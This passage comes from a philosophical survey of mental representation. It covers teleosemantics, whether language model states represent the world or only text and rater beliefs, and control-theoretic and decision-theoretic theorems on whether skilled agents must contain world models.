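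Each side is right about a different question. Papineau points out that inner causes are enough to explain bodily movements, but that content is needed to explain results in the world. Someone's belief that there are lobsters in a bay explains why they put their traps there, and the truth of the belief explains why they catch any. But the same pattern holds for the robot with the random file, which reaches its dock when its inner state matches the dock's position and misses when it does not. History adds a reason to call the miss an error and explains why the trained network has its weights, but it makes no difference to how either network steers. If guidance requires content in the historical sense, then two identical networks can steer two robots home in the same way while only one of the robots is guided by an inner state.

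### Errors that the system can detect

A frog knows nothing of its evolutionary history, and Mark Bickhard has objected that an error that exists only in light of that history makes no difference to the animal. He requires that a system be able to detect its own errors. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski have defended a similar requirement, and suggest that a system can meet it by checking its states against one another for inconsistency, without an independent way of finding out the truth.

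They are right that detecting errors matters, because a system cannot learn from a mistake it does not detect. People who put on prism glasses adjust their aim after some misses. But their first reach was already wrong, because the visual system had put the object in the wrong place. If error began only when the system detected it, there would have been nothing to detect. Bickhard can reply that a system needs only the ability to detect such errors, and need not detect every one. But the unrepaired dead reckoner lacks this ability, and its false home vector explains where it stops just as well as it would in a robot that could detect the mistake.

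It is also unclear what information a mismatch gives the system. Suppose the dead reckoner's vector reads (0, 0) but no current arrives. The vector may be wrong, or the charging contacts may be dirty. A circuit that compares the vector with the current detects only that they do not match. To count as detecting an error in the vector, and not just a difference between two voltages, the circuit must have the function of catching such errors, and the obvious way to explain how it got that function is by evolution, learning or design. So error detection depends on the kind of functions teleosemantics describes and cannot replace them.

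### Wu's argument about the first representations

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu is interested in states that stand for something, that the system uses in ways sensitive to what they stand for, and whose errors are failures "recognized within the system's own organization". Wu accepts that teleosemantics can explain why an existing representation has the content it has, and that natural selection itself does not presuppose representation. But Wu argues that selection fixes a state's content only where later processes already use the state as a guide, and that a system with such processes is already organised to use content. Explaining how the system came to be organised that way raises the same problem again.

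A teleosemanticist can reply that the first consumers did not have to use anything as a representation. *E. coli* bacteria swim in a straight line and tumble in a new, random direction when they detect a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals. Suppose that their ancestors tumbled at random times, and that a molecule on their surface happened to change shape when a harmful chemical stuck to it, but had no effect on the motor that made them tumble. Then a mutation allowed the altered molecule to trigger tumbling. The mutants escaped the chemical more often and left more descendants. Many generations later, the connection between the molecule and the motor exists because it helped bacteria to escape. This gives the molecule's change of shape a function and, on consumer-based theories, a content.

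Wu could answer that such a bacterium still lacks the relevant kind of representation because nothing in it registers a false alarm. That is true, but the argument would then depend on the requirement that errors be detectable, and no longer on the idea that use presupposes content. Selection could also add error detection gradually, for instance by favouring animals in which a response weakens after it fails. Wu is right that a sketch like this does not explain how reasoning or the combining of concepts began.

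The reply commits its defenders to saying that bacteria have representations. Tyler Burge objects that calling bacteria's simple reactions representations explains nothing about them. Some teleosemanticists accept that bacteria represent and argue that describing them this way is useful. Peter Schulte proposes a stricter version of the theory, on which sensory representation requires perceptual constancy, such as the ability to register an object as the same size at different distances.

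## What training gives language models the function of representing

Evolution gave the bacterium's molecule its function, and learning gave one to a state in the jay's brain. Training might likewise give functions to a language model's internal states, because it tends to preserve those that help produce the desired output. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to Shea's theory as useful for such models because the theory relaxes the older demand for an evolutionary history.

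A language model's training consists mostly of text and people's judgments of text. Suppose a model names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. The internal state that produces this answer might have the function of representing a fact about Poland, which words tend to follow others, or what people believe about Poland. Any of these would lead to "Warsaw", so we cannot tell from the answer alone which is right.

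### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Language models compute with lists of numbers called vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that these models face the same problem. The question is whether a model's vectors refer to anything in the world, apart from how people interpret its output.

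Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the sceptical answer in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages in English through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The islanders use one of the signals to talk about coconuts, but nothing connects the octopus's use of that signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position, however sensible its replies look.

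Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing reference from other things researchers call grounding, such as links between a word and sensory images or database entries. Those links only join one representation to another. An image of a dog inside a machine would need its own connection to dogs, so adding a camera does not automatically solve the problem. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state because it carries that information.

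They think language models can meet the information condition fairly easily. If Poland had a different capital, the people who wrote the training text would have written different sentences. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people constantly write about absent, past or imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is less of a problem for lasting facts, such as which city is a capital. It is harder to say what training selects for, since the same text also carries information about language and about its writers' beliefs.

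### Training on people's preferences

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, raters rank a model's answers only by how truthful they are. States that carry information about the world help the model to give answers that raters prefer. Training therefore strengthens or keeps these states, and they acquire the function of carrying that information. The argument has four premises, which call for different kinds of evidence:

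- Preference training selects some internal states over others. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's states, and their effects on its answers, before and after the training.
- The raters' standard depends on how the world is. It matters here what instructions the raters had and whether they looked up the facts.
- States survive because they carry information about the world, and not just about what raters like to read. Only cases where the two come apart can show this.
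- The states help to produce the answers. Interventions on them can show this.

A model does not have to be very accurate for its states to have the function of representing. If it names the wrong capital, the state behind the answer has failed to perform its function, as a heart does when it cannot pump.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that preference training is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether its states have content, since many simple organisms have states with content. They also accept that, as with the two matching weight files, models with identical weights can differ in content. If a model that had gone through only pre-training,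 the first phase on existing text, happened to end up with the same weights as a finished chatbot, the states that refer to something in the chatbot because of preference training would refer to nothing in the pre-trained model.

Their reply is fair, but the states that lead a chatbot to "Warsaw" probably formed during pre-training, and preference training may have hardly changed them. A defender can say that keeping useful states also counts as selection, as when evolution maintains eyes that first appeared long ago. The defender would then need evidence that preference training would have weakened these states if they had led to false answers.

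### What the raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the teleosemantic condition about selection. It concludes that training after pre-training directs a model's states towards the human beliefs that people express in text and in ratings of answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback, and they can distort those truths.

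A comparison with the frog supports this conclusion. A frog gets no food from a pellet, but a chatbot gets the same reward for a false answer as for a true one if the rater believes it. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 50 of them. A state that matched the facts would agree with the raters on 950 answers, while a state that matched the raters' beliefs would agree on all 1,000. The raters' beliefs therefore explain the rewards better than the facts do.

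Arguably, a few misplaced rewards do not change what training selects for. A dog that is occasionally rewarded for finding a lump of earth its trainer mistook for a truffle is still learning to find truffles. But the dog can smell truffles, whereas the model has only text, which people wrote from their beliefs. A better test would use questions that raters often get wrong and specialists get right. A model that had learned to tell reliable writers from unreliable ones might have one state that matched the specialists' answer and another that matched the one raters would approve. Researchers could then change each state and see which one controls what the model writes.

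*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023; published in 2026) raises a broader objection. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals like the frog. A frog succeeds or fails through direct contact with the world, and its own need to eat and survive determines what counts as success. A chatbot is trained on text and succeeds by producing language that meets its raters' standard. The raters' judgements depend on the world, but Cojocariu thinks this gives the model only a second-hand connection to it. Cojocariu also insists that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". The frog's cells respond while a fly is in view and stop when it leaves, whereas real fires have affected a model's weights only through what people wrote about them.

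Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon form new associations with words like "heavy", "outside" and "storm", since going outside unprotected would kill them. The model still outputs advice to step outside for fresh air, and this would start to change only once people trained it on text from Mars.

The example shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states lack content. The map reader also drives to the wrong place after someone moves its dock, because its floor plan has become false. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but that map still represents Earth. Requiring a state to keep varying with what it represents would also exclude too much, since people can think about Napoleon even though he is dead. A state also seem able to have content when its standard of correctness comes from someone else's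 needs, because the dead reckoner's vector can be false even though only the robot's owners needed the robot to reach the dock.

Cojocariu can answer that, unlike the model, people who think about Napoleon have met other people and seen other things. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference from the biological case. But in the paper they argue that this dependence concerns how a model's states come to refer, not whether they do.

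Cojocariu's own view is more radical than the objection. On this view, a cat stalking a mouse has a close connection with the mouse, built up through past encounters, but the connection involves no content. If that is right, the content claim about guidance fails for the cat as well as the chatbot.

### Predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's internal states a function concerned with the world. Pre-training rewards only predicting the next token, but there are far more possible descriptions than situations, so keeping track of the situation can be much more efficient than memorising descriptions.

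Suppose a model trains on logs of the dead reckoner's trips. Each log lists ten moves of 1 m north, south, east or west, then gives the way back to the dock. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists, but the robot can end up in only 121 places. Training reduces the loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model treated the 121 possible ways back as equally likely, its loss on each would be log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. Keeping a running count of the moves in each direction could bring the loss close to zero, even for lists the model had never seen.

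The argument requires that tracking the situation take fewer resources than other solutions, and that the model actually learn to do it. Coelho Mollo and Millière support the first condition with a mathematical result that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. For the second, they cite a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. They expect models to learn this kind of solution only in limited domains, where strict rules govern the text.

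Training must also have kept the tracking state because it matches the situation, not merely because it matches the text, and this is much harder to establish. If the robot's compass were wired backwards, so that every log had east and west swapped, a model would learn to predict the logs equally well. The same would be true if someone had made up the logs and there were no robot, because training checks the predictions only against the logs. Similarly, the moves in an Othello transcript determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the transcript.

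*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together and how often. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about word embeddings, which are vectors that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to one algorithm that produces embeddings, and argues that the embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says that models learn patterns "in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself". Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole language model as a kind of scientific model and takes it to represent a class of appropriate text defined by the model's makers.

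These views may be right about the function of a pre-trained model as a whole, but part of the model could still represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), stress that a training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet it produced eyes that track flies. Williams describes how something similar might happen in a language model. To continue a text by someone who knows little geography, a model might start from a country's real capital and alter it to get a likely mistake. Its output would be false, but an earlier internal state would represent the capital correctly.

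### Matching the structure of the world

Showing that a model's activations resemble the world in structure is not enough to show that they have the function of representing it. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to models trained only on text, and found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. But writers also use words for similar colours in similar ways. The models may therefore rely on the match between their activations and the text, and the activations may match the colours only because the text does.

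Williams holds that a structural correspondence gives states content only if the system uses it and that use explains the system's success at some task. This means later processing must respond to the relations among the states, and success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

Some evidence suggests that processing responds to such relations. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its activations, which turned a state leading to "Poland" into one leading to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing a question about China, it could produce "Beijing". The method was unreliable. It had no effect in 37% of cases and often made the right city more probable without making it the model's answer. But the same operation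 worked for many countries, as one would expect if the network used a general relation between countries and capitals.

Success is harder to define for a model that only takes in and produces text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Like Shea, Williams uses a system's history to decide which task it has. Pre-training rewards probable text even when it is false, so prediction is the task of a model that has had no other training. Preference training penalises some answers because they are false, so Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that it can give a model the task of getting things right. The worry about raters' beliefs applies here too, since raters who hadn't heard about the move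 would still reward "Warsaw".

Williams also proposes an experiment. Text may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations among them match either the real capitals or these word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. For a purely pre-trained model, performance means how well it predicts text. If matching the real capitals improved text prediction more, the model would very probably be using facts about capitals to predict text.

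In 2023, Chen and colleagues changed the activations that two models produced for the name of a city. Pushing these activations away from values that fitted the city's real latitude and longitude made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards those values helped only a little. This is evidence that the models used the activations. But Williams points out that the researchers did not try the corresponding changes for word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text. The activations could therefore still represent patterns in text that happen to follow geography.

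### Images, tools and real tasks

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that what a model's training rewards matters more than whether its input includes more than text. Training rewarded CLIP, an OpenAI model, only for matching images with their captions, so they doubt that its states refer to things in the world. In SayCan, a Google system, a language model broke requests such as help with a spilled drink into steps that a robot could carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot did not change what its states represented. By the same reasoning, merely connecting a chatbot to a search engine would not change what its states represent.

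They take a different view of newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and movements together. They argue that some of the states in these models survive training because those states help the robot act successfully. How well this answers the sceptics depends on what the training rewards. A model rewarded for matching movements that a human operator recorded is again learning to predict what people do, whereas one rewarded for lifting a cup succeeds only if the cup leaves the table, regardless of what people believe.

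Software offers a similar case without a robot. Developers often reward language models for writing programs that pass automatic tests. A model might come to track whether a loop will stop one item too soon, because programs with that mistake fail. Once someone has written the tests, the result doesn't depend on raters' opinions or on how common a phrase is in text. Training on tests therefore makes a stronger case for a world-directed function than training on ratings does, although the only part of the world involved is what computers do when they run code. Flawed tests weaken the case because they can reward programs that do the wrong thing. Success at programming also would not give a function to the model's states about unrelated subjects, such as Poland.

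*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects this approach, arguing that even a system with a rich inner model of its surroundings depends on human interpretation for its significance, partly because designers decide what counts as relevant. But choosing a system's goal is different from interpreting its states. Designers also chose the dead reckoner's goal, yet a false vector will send it to the wrong place even if nobody interprets the numbers.

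Even states with content might not represent what people expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but fit no human concept. A state could then be about the world without meaning "capital of Poland" or anything else a person would think to look for.

### Meaning in the output

Grindrod doubts whether a model's inner states have functions concerned with the world, but argues that its words can be meaningful anyway. An ant that traces "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand by chance has not used the sentence, and neither has a parrot that has learned to make the sounds. Grindrod thinks language models differ from both, because what words mean depends on a language that already exists. On the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, people who never met Napoleon can pick up his name from those who did,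 and a model could use "Napoleon" in this way. On Millikan's account, words have functions because of what they have done for past speakers and hearers, and new copies of a word inherit its function.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also contrasts models with waves that leave marks on sand, since a model selects words through a process causally connected to their use in the training text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them. The paper holds that if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

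Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, argue that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from human text. They find new names harder to explain. If a model finds an unknown fault in a program and calls it "the Tuesday bug", it cannot have inherited the reference, because nobody has used that name for the fault before. They note that beliefs, desires and intentions in the model would explain how the name refers to the fault.

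Even if Grindrod is right, it does not follow that content guides the model. A printed railway timetable has meaning, but that meaning does not help run the printer. Similarly, "Warsaw" on a screen could refer to the city even if the states that produced it tracked only patterns of words.

### How the theories compare

Goldstein and Levinstein make the broadest case that language models represent the world. They survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, and use experiments on networks to argue that the models meet key conditions of each. They also reply to the objections that models receive only text, that nobody trains them to represent the world, and that they just repeat what they have memorised. They are more cautious about whether models have minds, because that would also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for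 such dispositions inconclusive.

The agreement between theories is weaker support than it seems, because they rely on much of the same evidence. If a probe can decode a city's location from a model's activations, that helps to satisfy an informational theory and may also reveal a structural correspondence. But it does not show whether the model succeeds because its states match the location or because they match what people write about it. Most of the disagreements in the table depend on questions of this kind.

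| Theory | Verdict on language models | Contested premise |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Coelho Mollo and Millière and Goldstein and Levinstein: states carry information about the world | Information counts even if it reaches the model only through people's writing |
| Structural correspondence | Williams: content about the world is possible but not yet shown | A match with the world, not with word statistics, explains success |
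| Teleosemantics, pre-training alone | Coelho Mollo and Millière: about the world in limited domains. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*: about co-occurrence statistics | States survive because they track what the text describes |
| Teleosemantics, with preference training | Coelho Mollo and Millière: about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*: about human beliefs. Cojocariu: only a borrowed connection | Rewarding answers that raters think true selects for tracking the truth |
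| Theories of word meaning | Grindrod: outputs can have meaning even if inner states do not | Using a word meaningfully does not require the right intentions |

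## Mathematical results on whether skilled behaviour needs an internal model

The theories so far start from a state inside a system and are meant to explain what gives it content. Engineers and computer scientists have instead started from good performance and tried to prove that any system that performs that well must contain a model of its surroundings. If a proof of this kind covered all skilled behaviour, even the beacon follower would need a model of the hall.

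### The good regulator theorem

A famous early attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose actions combine with events in the rest of a system to produce an outcome. They assumed that each event s has a fixed probability, and they described the regulator by p(r|s), the probability that it takes action r when s occurs. On their definition, regulation succeeds when the outcomes z vary as little as possible, which means that the entropy

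H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

is at its minimum. It is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a heated greenhouse faces both cold and warm nights. Heating keeps it mild on a cold night but makes it too hot on a warm one. Without heating, it is mild on a warm night and too cold on a cold one. A regulator that heats only on cold nights keeps the greenhouse mild every night, so the entropy of the outcome is zero.

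Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event with the same action, so its action is a function of the event, r = h(s). In the greenhouse, h takes "cold" to "on" and "warm" to "off". If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event with two actions that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability towards one of them would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator could not be among the best. If the two actions led to the same outcome, the regulator could drop one without changing the outcome. For example, a regulator with two identical heaters could choose between them at random each cold night, which would work just as well as always using the same one but would be needlessly complicated.

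Here "model" means only the function h. The proof does not require the regulator to predict anything or keep a record. Watt's governor comes close to qualifying as a model, since its valve setting depends on the engine's speed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a regulator that ignores the system can qualify. If the greenhouse is insulated well enough to stay mild every night without heating, the best regulator leaves the heater off, and h maps both kinds of night to "off". The switch then counts as a model of the weather under this definition, even though it carries no information about the weather.

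The theorem also proves less than its title claims, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators and not every good one, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged. They also admitted that, because "model" has so many definitions, it might seem possible to prove "practically any assertion one likes". They still concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must form models of its environment, but their proof supports this only in the sense of "model" that also includes an unused heater switch.

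### The internal model principle

We can learn more about what happens inside a regulator from a result that control engineers proved in the 1970s. Suppose a robot should travel at 1 m/s, but a steady slope slows it by 0.2 m/s. One controller boosts the speed by three times the current error, which is the gap between the target speed and the actual speed. The robot settles at 0.95 m/s, where the error is 0.05 m/s and the boost is 0.15 m/s. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but could not remove it, because the boost would be zero if the error were zero.

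Another controller keeps a running total by adding half of the current error to its boost every second. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, then to 0.05 and so on, while the boost climbs towards 0.2 and stays there. Engineers call this integral control, and *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes it as historically the clearest success of regulation theory.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the general idea: a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track. His elementary version makes four assumptions:

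- Whatever state the whole system starts in, it settles into a pattern driven by the outside world.
- Regulation is then perfect.
- The outside world affects the controller only when there is an error.
- The controller's states still differ when the state of the outside world differs.

It follows that, once regulation is perfect, the controller's state changes in step with the outside world's. With no error to respond to, the controller has to generate the right correction itself. For a steady slope, a constant number is enough. If the ground rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same frequency. Wonham quotes the Mississippi pilot who taught Mark Twain to learn the river so well that "you can always steer by the shape that's in your head".

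The boost of 0.2 is much closer to a representation than the function h is. It persists when no error is reaching the controller, and it matches the effect of the slope. If someone changed it to 0.3, the robot would go 0.1 m/s too fast until the errors brought the boost back down. The controller therefore uses the boost in the weak sense, and the boost can reasonably be called stored content.

But the principle applies to perfect regulation, and many skills do not need to be perfect. The robot that settles at 0.95 m/s, for example, keeps no running total. The principle also rests on demanding assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the assumptions behind a standard version and find one hard to motivate. Wonham himself says that the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and does not cover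 learning or problem-solving.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

A controller usually has one task, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probability P is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

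They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions. A goal may require something now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and an agent may be free to complete any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

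The agent is a policy, a rule that maps the history so far and the current goal to an action. It counts as sufficiently general if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The definition places no conditions on how developers built or trained the agent.

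The proof shows how to recover the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose each attempt by a robot to drive up a slippery ramp succeeds with probability 0.7. An analyst who does not know this figure gives the robot the goal of either sounding its horn and then reaching the top at most k times in 10 attempts, or flashing its light and then reaching the top more than k times. The robot's first action shows which bet it has taken. The analyst repeats this for every k from 0 to 10.

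| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash light |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash light |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Sound horn |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Sound horn |

The best possible agent switches to the horn at k = 7, so the analyst estimates the probability as 7/10 = 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since an agent facing a ramp with a probability of 0.73 would switch at the same point. In general, the theorem guarantees an estimate P̂ with

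|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt adds two sub-goals (driving at the ramp and ending up in the right place) and the first action adds one more. The best possible agent has δ = 0, which gives an error bound of √(0.42/20), or about 0.145. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, giving estimates between 0.6 and 0.8, and the bound rises to about 0.205. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

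The better an agent is at long tasks, the more accurate the model an analyst can extract from its choices. But the guarantee improves slowly. To bring the bound for the ramp down to 0.01, the agent would need to be competent at goals with 2,100 attempts (a depth of 4,201). Agents also don't need to have learned about rare events. If the ramp worked only one time in a hundred, the best agent would sound its horn for every k, and the analyst would estimate the probability as zero.

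Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell at a rate of about 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's strict condition may therefore matter less in practice, at least in small environments like this one.

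In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even perfect performance on such goals puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Suppose the robot only ever has to choose the action most likely to put it at the top of the ramp at the next step. It needs to know that driving fast works better than driving slowly, but it will choose the same action whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.1.

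The paper presents its main theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. The theorem counts against the idea that a highly general agent could be built without learning what its actions lead to. It does not apply to the can-collecting robot Herbert or to the beacon follower, because neither can take on new goals.

### Randomness, poor visibility and simpler goals

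*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. For these agents, δ has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the horn and the light would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the ramp.

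Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either on reaching the top in each of its first r attempts or on sliding back in its first attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of sliding back, but the chance of four in a row is 0.240, which is lower. An ideal agent therefore switches its bet between r = 3 and r = 4. From this switch alone, an analyst can work out that the probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

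The result extends to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof set no time limit, so after the first action an agent can do no better than move at random until it happens to reach the right place. The agent's skill therefore lies entirely in choosing the first action. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of where the agent really is. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

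The theorem seems less like an account of skilled action because the goals that reveal an agent's model test whether it can judge odds in advance. That is only a small part of what a delivery robot or a foraging animal has to do.

### Recovering a model and consulting one

Two robots face the original ramp bets. One, the planner, stores the number 0.7, uses it to calculate the chances for each k, and takes the better bet. The other has a table with 11 rows, one for each k, that lists only the first action, which is "flash" for k from 0 to 6 and "horn" for k from 7 to 10. Both make the same choices, so the analyst recovers 0.7 from each.

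The two robots differ internally. If someone changes the planner's 0.7 to 0.3, its switching point moves from 7 to 3, so it changes its bet for four values of k. Any other plan that involves the ramp, such as whether to take the long way round, changes too. The robot with the table has no single entry that would do this, since changing one row changes only one bet. The planner uses a model of the ramp, while the other robot has only a table from which an analyst can work one out.

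Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show how an agent uses its model, or even that it plans. The theorem does show that there must be a lasting internal difference between a robot suited to this ramp and one suited to a ramp with a probability of 0.3, because the robot places its bet before its first attempt and so cannot learn about the ramp by trying. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the agent carries information about the ramp, but the theorem leaves open whether that information is in a format that other processes can use.

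The theorem also leaves little room for misrepresentation. It assumes that the agent succeeds, so the recovered probabilities must be roughly right. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent acts well according to its own model, which may be false, and the same procedure recovers that model. But as they say, this variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

A newer version of the good regulator theorem, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), makes the observer's role explicit. The observer decides what counts as a good outcome, then finds a set of pairs, each combining an inner state of the agent with a state of its surroundings. Every pair must be good and lead only to pairs in the set. The observer interprets an agent in a given inner state as believing that its surroundings are among those paired with that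 state. The paper proves that these "beliefs" always change as a reasoner's should, given what the agent does and senses, so every successful regulator has a model in this sense.

A doorstop also has a model in this sense. An observer can interpret its single inner state as a permanent belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial because the belief never changes, and contrast it with the beliefs of a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. They conclude that the model depends as much on how the observer interprets the system as on the system itself, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

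Their theorem could be true of every skilled system without showing which ones contain representations. A doorstop has no inner state that varies with the door, so nothing in it could guide behaviour by standing for the door's position. Neither theorem covers what happens when someone changes the detective's inner states, which determines whether those states guide behaviour by standing for something.

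### Too many inputs to memorise

A table with 11 rows is easy to build, but a table that met Richens and colleagues' full definition of an agent would need far more rows. In a world with only two states and two actions, there are 16 sets of state-action pairs and three timings, which makes 48 basic goals and 48² = 2,304 sequences of two. An agent may face any selection of these sequences as alternatives, and there are 2²³⁰⁴ selections, or more than 10⁶⁹³. Many selections amount to the same task, but a plain table would still have separate entries for them.

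In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) makes a similar argument about the senses. He uses a greyscale photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. The number of possible pictures of this size far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, so a system that learned a separate response to each picture could never see enough of them. The same problem arises for a fruit fly, which has only about 5,600 light-sensitive cells. Even if each cell could only be on or off, there would be more than 10¹⁶⁸⁰ patterns.

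Yet image-recognition networks with tens of millions of adjustable numbers can identify cats in photographs they have never processed. Poldrack attributes this to how well their structure suits the physical world, where, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to belong together and a cat is still a cat if the picture shifts slightly. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must have inner states that correspond systematically to the world's structure and help cause the system's behaviour. He makes exceptions for toy problems, such as choosing between a few slot machines, and allows that some habits may rely on learning without a model.

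The counting argument is convincing against a table with one entry per input, but a system can avoid such a table with very little representation. If each of the beacon follower's two antennas distinguished 1,000 signal levels, there would be a million pairs of readings, and the robot would handle all of them by turning towards the side with the larger reading. The robot fits Poldrack's conclusion about inner states, because the difference between the readings tracks the dock, but it uses no stored content.

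Memorising can also work if a system has a good measure of similarity. It might store 1,000 labelled photographs and give each new one the label of the closest match. Its success would then depend mostly on the rule for comparing pictures, which would have to ignore differences that do not matter, such as a small shift. Poldrack could fairly say that this rule reflects the structure of the world, but a rule can do so without any state that represents that structure. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so they respond to an edge in the same way wherever it appears. Engineers built these networks to work as if edges look alike everywhere, but nothing in the networks has to represent that fact.

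## Animal experiments and a survey of brain scientists

Experiments are needed to test whether a particular inner state guides an animal, because no theorem can show this. Experimenters can change the state, or the conditions it depends on, and see what the animal does. The most useful experiments for testing the storage claim are those in which the thing the animal acts on is absent.

### Desert ants that run to the wrong place

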